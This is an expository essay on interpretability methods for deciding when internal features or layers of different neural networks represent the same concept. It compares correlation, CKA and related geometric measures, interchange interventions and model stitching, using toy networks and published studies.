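# Functional interchangeability as a test of when two internal features are the same concept

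## What would make two internal features the same concept?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the field concerns features, which are patterns in a network's internal numbers that seem to stand for something a person can name, such as a threat, a French word or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often say that two features, in one network or in two, represent the same concept. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list the universality of features across models among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer what networks compute.

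Functional interchangeability is one test of whether two features are the same concept. Two features pass if one can replace the other while the network runs and the network produces the output it should. Other tests check, without intervening on the network, whether the two features rise and fall together or whether they arrange inputs in the same pattern. These tests can give different results for the same pair of features, as a network with two units can show.

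### Layers, activations and features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. The list at a given layer is called the network's activation, or hidden state, at that layer, and each entry in the list is a unit. Language models process text in pieces called tokens and compute a separate activation for each token at every layer. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe the result as a set of parallel streams, one for each token position, which every layer reads from and writes to.

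Suppose the hidden state of a toy network that scores texts for threats consists of two units, a and b. Both equal 1 on a threatening text and 0 on any other. The rest of the network computes the output as 3a, so a threatening text scores 3, a harmless one scores 0, and b affects nothing downstream.

In real networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore treat the activation as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and look for features as directions in that space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", which suggests a direction for gender. A feature's strength on a given input is how far the activation extends along its direction. In the toy network,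 a is the direction (1, 0) and b is the direction (0, 1).

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, place the days of the week around a circle. The survey also describes a case in which finding a linear representation depended on how the researchers described the concept. A model trained on records of the board game Othello seemed not to represent the colours of the stones in a clearly linear way, since linear classifiers recovered them with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers used the classifiers to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

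It is safest to treat a feature as a candidate, meaning a direction, a subspace (several directions taken together) or a dictionary unit that somebody proposes as the carrier of a concept. Dictionary units come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few units from a large learned dictionary. Proposing a candidate does not establish that it deserves its label, or that two candidates deserve the same one.

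### Observing and intervening

Researchers can test a candidate by observation, running the network on many inputs, recording the activations and looking for patterns. They usually use a probe, which is a direction or small classifier for detecting from an activation whether a concept is present. They can also intervene by changing an activation while the network runs and seeing what happens downstream.

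In the toy network, a probe on b detects threatening texts without error, although b has no effect on anything. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a network that takes three integers i, j and k and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold i + j, k, and i + j + k, and their output weights are 0, 0 and 1. A probe would find i + j and k perfectly encoded in the first two units, which contribute nothing to the output.

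Millière and Buckner make the point with a pond. Throw block letters into the water, and someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They cite three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories place on representation: the activation pattern must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be possible for the system to get the feature wrong. Probing bears only on the condition about information. Unit b meets that one and fails the one about influence. (The toy network cannot illustrate error, since a is right by construction.)

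One form of intervention, ablation, disables part of the activation, often by setting it to zero. On a threatening text, setting a to 0 drops the output from 3 to 0, while setting b to 0 leaves it at 3. Another form, steering, adds a direction to the activation to push behaviour towards a concept. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known example, in which researchers increased a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the model wrote more about the bridge.

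A third form copies a value from one run of the network into another. In an example from Millière and Buckner, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin", but replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", the component holds information that helps produce the answer.

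### Three candidate answers

Are a and b the same concept?

The correlation answer is that two features are the same concept if they fire together. Li, Yosinski and colleagues gave an early, explicit version of this answer in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights and recorded every unit over a large set of images. They then computed the correlation between each pair of units, which is the average product of their deviations from the mean, divided by the product of their standard deviations. They chose correlation because it doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. Some units had a counterpart in another network with a correlation close to 1, while the worst-matched units had a best correlation of about 0.3. In the toy network, if a share p of the texts is threatening, the covariance of a and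 b and the variance of each all equal p(1 − p), so the correlation is exactly 1.

Researchers still reason this way. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary for four language models from different families. They found that each dictionary unit took correlated values across the models even when each model selected its active units independently, and they interpreted this as a sign that the units carry "the same linear concept across models". Researchers also use similar scores to link features to human labels. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats a neuron's concept as the label that best matches its activity on a similarity score, such as accuracy, correlation or overlap.

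The geometry answer looks at arrangement. Each text occupies a point in activation space, and two representations match if they lay out the same texts in the same way relative to one another. A widely used score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, give its linear form for two representations φ and σ:

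CKA(φ, σ) = ‖Cov(φ, σ)‖² / (‖Cov(φ)‖ · ‖Cov(σ)‖)

Here Cov is the matrix of covariances between units, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. For two single units, the formula reduces to the squared correlation, so a and b again score 1.

When representations have more than one dimension, two layers can have the same geometry even if a unit in one correlates with no unit in the other. For example, rotating the toy hidden state by 45 degrees changes its units to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Threatening texts move from (1, 1) to (√2, 0) but stay the same distance from the harmless ones, and CKA between the old layer and the new one is 1. But the second new unit is always 0, so it has no correlation with anything. Geometric similarity can also be measured in more than one way. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish scores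 that depend on the overall layout, such as CKA, from scores that depend only on which inputs are nearest neighbours, and found that the two kinds supported different conclusions about whether models are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute part of that finding and consider convergence of the overall layout an open question.

The interchange answer depends on what happens when we copy a feature's value from one run into another. If the toy network runs on a harmless text with the value of a copied in from a threatening one, the output goes from 0 to 3. Copying in the value of b instead leaves the output at 0. By this standard a and b are different, although they are identical by the other two.

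The disagreement is not limited to two-unit examples. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that representation and function can vary independently in two-layer linear networks, where the hidden state is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same, because the two changes cancel, but it can arrange the hidden layer very differently. In one solution they chose, the hidden activations of the training items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still performed its task. The same hidden representation can also support different functions, depending on the weights that follow it.

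We still have to decide, partly on philosophical grounds, which of the answers should count as "same" and whether interchangeability should define concept identity or only be evidence for it.

### Features, layers and models

Claims of sameness also differ in what they compare. The question about a and b concerns two features in one model. Much of the literature instead compares two whole layers, usually from different models. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) sorts similarity measures into representational ones, which compare the activations of intermediate layers, and functional ones, which compare outputs. A third kind of claim compares a feature in one model with a feature in another, as when someone says that two language models share a direction for refusing requests.

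A second toy network shows that two layers can match perfectly without revealing which of their features correspond. Its hidden units, a′ and b′, are again both 1 on threatening texts and 0 otherwise, but its output is 3b′. The two networks have the same hidden-layer values and the same outputs on every text, so the CKA between their hidden layers is 1. But this doesn't identify which unit in the second network corresponds to a. Correlation doesn't either, because a correlates perfectly with both a′ and b′.

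Copying values between the networks does show which features match, provided the copying runs in both directions. Copying a's value on a threatening text into b′ while the second network processes a harmless one raises the output from 0 to 3. Copying the value of b′ into a raises the first network's output as well. Any other pairing fails in at least one direction, because values copied into a′ or b have no effect. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) builds this two-way requirement into a method for real networks. Two models rarely have matching axes or even the same number of units, so the method also needs an alignment map, which is a function, usually linear, that converts activations from one model's space to the other's.

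Two layers can also match when their individual units do not. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might devote six units to human faces and another five. The two sets could span the same subspace, but a one-to-one pairing would leave one unit unmatched.

### Two meanings of "swap"

Saying that one feature "can replace" another is ambiguous because it doesn't specify where the replacement value comes from. Here, "the reader of a" means the part of the toy network that computes 3a. Suppose the network is processing a harmless text and outputs 0, and someone makes one of the following changes.

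| Value inserted | Where it goes | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| b, from the same harmless text | a's reader | 0 |
| a, from a threatening text | a's own place | 3 |
| b, from a threatening text | b's own place | 0 |
| b, from a threatening text | a's reader | 3 |

The top row is a same-input swap, which cannot change anything because a and b are equal on that text. On a threatening text, the reader receives b's value of 1 instead of a's value of 1, and the output stays at 3. More generally, if b(x) = a(x) for every input x, any reader gives the same result on b(x) as on a(x). If the two features correlate perfectly but have different scales, a fixed linear conversion makes them equal before the swap. Every perfectly correlated pair therefore passes a same-input swap, whatever role either feature has in the network.

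The two middle rows are different-input swaps, and they distinguish a from b. The inserted value differs from the one it replaces, so the output could change, but it changes only for a. The value must go into the feature's own place, because b's value also works once it reaches a's reader, as the bottom row shows. The two texts must also differ in the concept, since copying a from one harmless text into another would leave the output at 0 too.

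Model stitching uses the same-input swap. A researcher joins the early layers of one frozen model to the late layers of another through a small trained map. In the notation of Bansal and colleagues, the hybrid computes A₍>ℓ₎(s(r(x))), where r is the early part, s is the map and A₍>ℓ₎ is everything in the other model after layer ℓ. The only input is x, so the late layers receive a translated activation for the same text they would have processed in their own model. The researcher then measures the stitching penalty, which is the rise in error compared with the intact model.

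Interchange interventions use the different-input swap, with a base input that the network is processing and a source input that supplies the value to copy. Stanford AI Lab explains the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. On the base [1, 3, 5], the network outputs 9. If a hidden unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, its value on the source [4, 5, 6] is 4 + 5 = 9, and copying that value into the base run should change the output to 9 + 5 = 14. Copying the unit's value from the base itself would leave the output at 9 whatever the unit represented.

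Both procedures go by similar names in the literature. Bansal and colleagues describe stitching as "swapping out" layers, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls it a rigorous test of "functional interchangeability". *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) describes standard stitching more narrowly, as a test of whether the later layers of one model can use the other's representations. The two toy networks pass that test. Joining the early part of the first network to the output of the second, with a map that leaves both units unchanged, produces a hybrid that computes 3b. This is correct on every text, even though the first network never used b on its own.

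## What do CKA and other geometric measures show?

Most of the evidence on geometric measures concerns CKA, which Gröger and colleagues call a dominant tool for comparing the representations of deep networks.

### How the measures work

Put the activations of one layer into a matrix A, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Do the same for the other layer in a matrix B, and centre both by subtracting from every column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks and gave its linear form as

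CKA(A, B) = ‖BᵀA‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the covariance formula from the previous section in matrix notation. The numerator can also be read another way. AAᵀ is a table of how similar each input is to every other input in the one layer, BBᵀ is the same table for the other layer, and ‖BᵀA‖² is what you get by multiplying the matching entries and adding up. CKA is therefore high when the two tables agree.

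Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching them along a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to stretching. A measure unaffected by both rotation and stretching is unaffected by every invertible linear map, and they proved that such a measure gives the same score to all layers with as many independent units as there are inputs. They also argued that scale is informative, because networks trained from different random starting weights tend to have similar largest directions of variation.

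Three other measures appear often in this literature:

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It builds a table of similarities between inputs for each layer and, as *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) defines it, takes the Pearson correlation between the two tables.
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a direction in each layer such that the two correlate as strongly as possible, then for a further pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. Invertible linear maps have no effect on it.
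- Procrustes distance rotates one layer as close to the other as it will go and records the squared distance that remains. For layers scaled to unit size it runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2.

### Two examples on four inputs

Suppose model A has two hidden units and we run it on four inputs. One unit carries a topic feature with the values (10, 10, −10, −10). The other carries a causal feature with the values (1, −1, 1, −1). The output equals the causal feature, and the topic feature has no effect on it.

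Deleting the causal feature makes the output 0 on every input, yet CKA between the intact and damaged layers is about 0.99995. For the intact layer, AᵀA has 400 and 4 on its diagonal, so its norm is √(400² + 4²) ≈ 400.02. For the damaged layer, the norm of BᵀB is 400. Since ‖BᵀA‖² is 160,000, CKA is 160,000 / (400.02 × 400) ≈ 0.99995.

Restoring the causal feature and exchanging the two scales makes the topic feature (1, 1, −1, −1) and the causal feature 10(1, −1, 1, −1). A linear map can undo the exchange exactly by multiplying the topic feature by 10 and dividing the causal feature by 10. The network can also keep all its outputs if the weight that reads the causal feature falls from 1 to 0.1. But both diagonal entries of BᵀA are now 40, and CKA is 3,200 / 160,016, or about 0.02.

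This happens because of how CKA weights its comparisons. Kornblith and colleagues showed that it compares every principal direction of one layer with every principal direction of the other, and weights each comparison by the product of the variances along the two directions. The causal feature in model A has a tenth of the topic feature's amplitude, so it has a hundredth of the variance and a ten-thousandth of the weight.

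The other measures give a different picture of the same two changes:

| Change to model A | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the causal feature | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Exchange the two scales | 0.02 | 1 | 1.60 |

CCA looks best here because it reflects the loss of one of model A's two dimensions and is unaffected by the exchange. But the theorem about layers with many units limits its use. Four centred inputs span at most three independent directions, so any two layers with three independent units would get a CCA score of 1 on these inputs, whatever they computed. The same problem can arise in real networks, where layers have hundreds or thousands of units and researchers often compare them on about a thousand inputs.

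### Tests on trained networks

Whether such failures matter in practice depends on how trained networks distribute their variance. As a sanity check, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random weights and tested whether each layer's closest match in another network was the layer at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while no variant of CCA did so more than 15.1% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, later got only about 35% from CKA on small vision transformers. CKA also exposed a defect in a network made too deep by repeating its layers eight times. More than half of the layers scored as very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy had stopped improving before the halfway point.

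Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a test close to the deletion example on BERT, a language model. They removed a layer's principal components one by one, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a probe could still read a sentence's sentiment from what was left. Their baseline was the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random weights. In the last layer, they had to delete 97% of the components before CKA showed a difference larger than this baseline. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded the baseline after about 85% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

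A weighted variant of CCA reacted soonest, at about 55%, but it also reacted to harmless differences. By this measure, the seventh layers of two differently initialised BERTs were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues then built benchmarks that score a measure by how well it tracks differences in function. Procrustes distance did consistently well at tracking differences in probe accuracy. No measure beat chance on one set of models, which differed in how they handled unfamiliar data.

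Grant cites later critics, including Davari and colleagues (2022), who object that such measures are sensitive to outliers and large principal components, and that their scores can change under transformations that preserve a network's behaviour. The sensitivity to outliers follows from CKA's formula. If both layers place the same input far enough from all the rest, that input dominates both similarity tables and CKA approaches 1, however the two layers arrange the other inputs.

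Braun and colleagues, whose elephant-shaped hidden layer appeared in the previous section, worked out when geometry does reflect function in two-layer linear networks. They described all the weights that solve a task. In the solutions they call task-agnostic, the arrangement of inputs in the hidden layer depends on arbitrary choices of weights, while in those they call task-specific, the training data fix the arrangement up to rotation. The task-specific solutions are the ones with the smallest weights, or with the smallest hidden activations and output weights.

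They then let networks drift at random among solutions with identical outputs on the training data. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function, while scores among task-specific networks were stable. The results of another common method, predicting one layer's activations from another's by linear regression, depended more on which kind of solution the two networks had than on whether they computed the same function.

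So the value of geometry depends on whether training favours task-specific solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights favours them, but good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. They also suggest that gradient descent may favour such solutions by itself, and a nonlinear digit classifier that they trained from small initial weights ended up with a task-specific layout. However, they could rearrange that network's hidden layer into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted label for any training image. Model A isn't a task-specific solution, because most of its variance comes from a feature with no effect on the output. A language model's hidden state may well resemble Model A's on any one task, because the same activation has to serve many tasks at once.

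### Does CKA predict behaviour?

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, compared the CKA between language models with how the models behave together. They had all 276 possible pairs of 23 open-weight models play four cooperation games and carry out four creative tasks. They measured each pair's similarity as the average CKA over all pairs of layers, computed on ordinary text. Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better. In a game where one model gives a one-word clue to a secret word and the other guesses it, the predicted number of correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair. More similar pairs produced less novel work in all four creative tasks, though the effect was not always significant. The results held after controlling for model size and gaps in performance.

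This is good evidence that CKA measures a kind of similarity that is relevant to behaviour, but that similarity is broad. The association was strongest in early layers, which led Potter and colleagues to suggest that shared vocabulary and word meaning may explain it. The 276 pairs include 23 in which a model is paired with itself, and one of those has the highest score. CKA scores also depend on the texts used to compute them, and scores from mathematics problems agreed relatively poorly with scores from encyclopedia text.

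*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that similarity between models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and was concentrated in the layers before the models reached an answer. Randomly initialised models were more similar to one another than trained ones were. Some of the similarity between language models must therefore come from their shared architecture rather than from training.

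### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, an ambitious claim based on geometry. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If that were true, "the same concept in two models" might need no further definition, since all good models would be approaching the same arrangement of concepts.

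*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image and its caption, they found the image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model and the caption's ten nearest in the language model, then counted how many the two lists had in common. This overlap grew as the language models got better. Huh and colleagues preferred this measure to CKA, which showed only a weak trend.

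Early signs suggested that the convergence depended on the data. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, which found that alignment between separately trained models varied with how similar the two kinds of data were and how much information they shared. The critics of 2026 questioned the measurements themselves.

Gröger and colleagues showed that model size alone inflates similarity scores. For two unrelated layers, expected CKA is well above zero and grows with the ratio of units to inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also look more alike, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and having more pairs raises the chance of a high score. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only the part of the real score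 that exceeded what shuffling could produce. The correction reduced the correlation between vision-language CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Koepke and colleagues then tested whether models still share nearest neighbours in a larger collection. With only 1,024 items to choose from, two models may agree that one car is the nearest neighbour of another simply because there are few cars. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from between one and two shared neighbours out of ten to fewer than one in a hundred. Overlap stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow in step with the collection,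 which suggests that the models agree on broad categories but disagree within them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, but much less on how far apart they are. The study linked all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network connecting every point, and counted the links two models shared. This overlap also grew with capability after correction, even though a spanning tree covers the whole layout. When the lengths of the shared links had to agree as well, alignment weakened and the trend flattened.

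Shi and colleagues have replied to all three. They say the loss of the CKA trend came at least partly from correcting a maximum over layers. In one family of language models, this correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85, while at fixed layers the corrected trend kept its original sign. They say neighbour overlap collapsed partly because ten neighbours span shorter distances in a larger collection. About 88% of the tree links that models shared joined an input to its single nearest neighbour, so the spanning tree mostly repeats the neighbour test.

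The remaining evidence shows only that stronger vision and language models group inputs more similarly at a coarse grain. This is far from showing that their concepts are identical, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this convergence. It argues that without a criterion for what fixes the content of a representation, proponents of the hypothesis risk mistaking spurious correlation for representation, and that a stronger version may need an analysis based on tasks.

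*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) collects fourteen methods for translating between separately trained networks. In one, a researcher picks anchor examples and describes every other input by its angles to those anchors. The raw coordinates of two networks can't be compared directly, but the angles are often close enough for parts of different networks to work together without further training. This shows that the networks share real, usable structure, though the method requires someone to supply examples that correspond in the two networks.

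### Comparing sets of implementations

The strongest defence of geometry is Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026). They want to determine whether two networks solve a task by the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. Many different networks can implement one algorithm, so comparing a single pair of networks is unreliable, as the elephant example shows. Sun and Toneva instead compare sets of networks, and treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

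To sample from such a set, they start with a network's circuit, the part that produces its behaviour on the task, and intervene on components outside it. Each intervention produces a variant that differs in irrelevant ways but still implements the same algorithm. In model A, the variants would differ in the topic feature but share the causal one, which removes the source of CKA's error.

Their procedure, called Congruity, takes two networks and repeats the following steps:

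1. Make a variant of each network by intervening outside its circuit.
2. Check whether the first network's representation is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If so, add one point.
3. Do the same starting from the second network.

The distance measures how well a linear map can convert each network's representations into the other's. If the two networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be no closer than the other network, and each check should yield a point about half the time. After n rounds with s points, Congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|. Ten rounds contain twenty checks, so ten points give a score of 1 and twenty points give a score of 0.

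Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, built each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are as well as whether they are the same.

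The harder trial used pretrained language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the circuits for this task and found that GPT-2 small and medium share one, while the Pythia models share another. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model and compared representations on 200 sentences. Average Congruity within the two families was 0.73 and 0.92. Between GPT-2 and Pythia it was 0.13, which means a model was closer to its own variant in about 94% of checks. The grouping matched the known circuits across models from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were closer to GPT-2 models than their circuits would predict, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

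They also proved bounds in both directions. Write D for the distance between two algorithms, measured between their sets of implementations, and d for the distance between the two networks' representations. Then, under their assumptions,

(d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

The left side implies that the algorithms must differ if d is large and the other terms are small, so a shared mechanism requires similar representations. The right side implies that similar representations are sufficient for a shared mechanism, but only when the terms added to d are small. Each κ measures how far apart two implementations of the same algorithm can be. Δ limits how much the two networks' outputs differ, and L limits how much a representation can shift when the circuit changes. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of the circuit from the representation, so assuming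 that ω is small means assuming that the representation already contains what matters about the mechanism.

The remaining term, δ, is an error limit. The theorem covers a representation only if one linear map can recover the output from each layer and another can recover the layer from the output, both with error below δ. Model A's full hidden layer fails this condition badly, because no map can recover a topic feature of size 10 from an output that doesn't depend on it. The bounds become informative once we leave out the topic feature, and we know to leave it out because changing it doesn't affect the output. To use congruity, we likewise need to know which components lie outside the circuit. The best case for geometric measures therefore depends on interventions to decide which parts of the representations to compare.

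### One score for a whole layer

Congruity is a single number comparing two networks on a task, and CKA is a single number comparing two layers. Neither identifies a direction in activation space, so even a perfect score does not establish which features correspond. The two toy networks in the previous section are an example of this.

A high CKA score also doesn't show that two layers share a given concept. For example, a model B could have the same topic feature as model A, 10(1, 1, −1, −1), but have (1, −1, −1, 1) in place of A's causal feature. The two smaller features are uncorrelated, so each layer lacks a concept that the other has, yet CKA between the layers is 160,000 / 160,016, or about 0.9999.

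## Does stitching two models together show that they share a representation?

Model stitching sends one network's activations through the rest of another network. Experiments since 2022 have shown that two networks can pass this test while representing very different things. For several years, stitching had looked like a better test of shared representations than CKA, which compares two layers without running either network on the other's activations.

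### Joining two networks

Stitching uses a small map to join the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. The map is usually affine, meaning it multiplies the sender's activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Researchers train only the map, then compare the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs with the intact receiver's.

If the hybrid does about as well as the receiver, the two layers count as functionally similar. The same map applies to the activation at each image position in a convolutional network and to each token's activation in a transformer.

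Some map is necessary because separately trained networks spread their features over their units differently. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) reported that image classifiers joined without a map got more than 99% of images wrong. But the map also has to be weak, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining all of the receiver's late layers can hide the difference between a trained sender and a random one. When only a small map was trained, a random sender did badly, especially at deep layers. Random senders have been a common control since then.

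There are two main ways to train the map. Task loss matching adjusts it until the hybrid gives the right answers, or the same answers as the receiver. Direct matching brings the translated activation as close as possible to the receiver's own activation on the same input, without using the answers. Most of the early results came from task loss matching.

### The early case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method to test whether different networks capture the same visual information. Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. When the sender was trained on the same photographs, the hybrid's error was 43% with the networks joined at the first convolutional layer, 46% at each of the next three and 50% at the fifth. When the sender was trained to recognise scenes instead, the error was still 43% at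 the first layer but 65% at the fifth. They concluded that early layers are generic image codes and later ones are more specific to the task.

Bansal and colleagues extended this to networks that differed in many other ways. Two networks trained from different random weights could be joined at any layer with at most about 3% more error. Networks that had learned most of their features without labels could replace the early layers of a network trained with labels, with up to 5% more error. Early layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a receiving network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues saw these results as support for their "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations.

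They also argued that stitching avoids some of CKA's faults. If someone adds a thousand random units to a layer, the layer's CKA with the original falls, although nothing useful has changed. A stitch can discard the extra units.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently found that stitches between differently initialised classifiers work well. On one standard architecture, the worst hybrid kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. As the map trained, CKA between the translated activations and the receiver's own fell while the hybrid improved. They also stitched a network to itself, starting from a map that changed nothing, and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed.

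Csiszárik and colleagues presented these results as a warning about similarity scores such as CKA, and they are equally a warning about stitching. The receiver's answers stayed the same even though the map's outputs had moved away from the activations that the receiver normally computes.

### Distant layers that stitch well

Earlier researchers had mostly joined corresponding layers. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained sixteen small image classifiers of slightly different depths and joined every block of each one to every block of every other. A sender layer worked with nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, although they had expected it to work with only one or two at about the same depth. A layer close to the sender's output could feed a layer close to the receiver's input, even though the receiver would then process the image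 a second time.

They offered two explanations. One was that late layers keep more information than people think, or at least the class of the image, which may be all that a stitch needs to pass on. The other, which they called the hacking hypothesis, was that the map produces unrealistic activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answer. To test this, they measured how far the translated activations were from the receiver's own. The distance was usually larger than with a directly matched map, but not by enough to settle the question.

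### Colour patches, noise and birdsong

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew relied on different information. They gave each handwritten digit a background colour that matched its value, so a network could solve the task from either shape or colour. One network used shape because it had learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, while another used colour because it had learned to name the colour behind random digits. They could stitch the colour network into the shape network at every layer they tried, and the hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone.

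The colour network was trained on images containing digits, so it might have passed on some shape information by accident. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver trained on greyscale digits. They also trained and tested the map on colour patches, so neither the sender's data nor the map's contained digit shapes. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits. The hybrid scored 100% on the colour patches at every layer, with the receiver's "3" output standing for one colour, its "4" for another, and so on.

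They then tested stitching without a sender. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. These clusters stitched into the digit network as well as real activations did.

The same thing happened with larger networks and real data, though not at every layer:

| Sender | Receiver | Accuracy, earliest stitch | Accuracy, last stitch | Receiver's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
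| Clustered noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet with altered textures | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet with altered textures | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The birdsong receiver had learned to distinguish ten species using spectrograms, but in the hybrid it classified photographs. The altered textures in the last two rows force a network to rely on shape, whereas networks trained on ordinary ImageNet rely largely on texture. Stitching from the shape network into the texture network failed at every layer. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the shape network's weaker performance, which leaves its classes less well separated.

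Separation is their explanation for the successes too. When they increased the noise around each random vector until the clusters overlapped, accuracy dropped.

The threat-scoring network from the first section shows why separation is enough for stitching to succeed. Its output is 3a, where a should be 1 on a threatening text and 0 on a harmless one. Suppose a sender has a single unit, h, which holds the number of words in the text, and every threat in the data is 10 words long and every harmless text is 50. The affine map (50 − h)/40 turns 10 into 1 and 50 into 0, so the hybrid scores every text correctly even though the sender represents only length.

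The map (h − 10)/40 would give the opposite answers, also without error. The map determines which group of texts goes with which output. Smith and colleagues did this with a real network. They stitched it to itself and trained the map on labels shifted by one, so that a 0 should come out as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and so on. The hybrid learned the shifted labels, especially at later layers. Yet the network's activations for a 0 and a 1 must differ, or it couldn't distinguish them.

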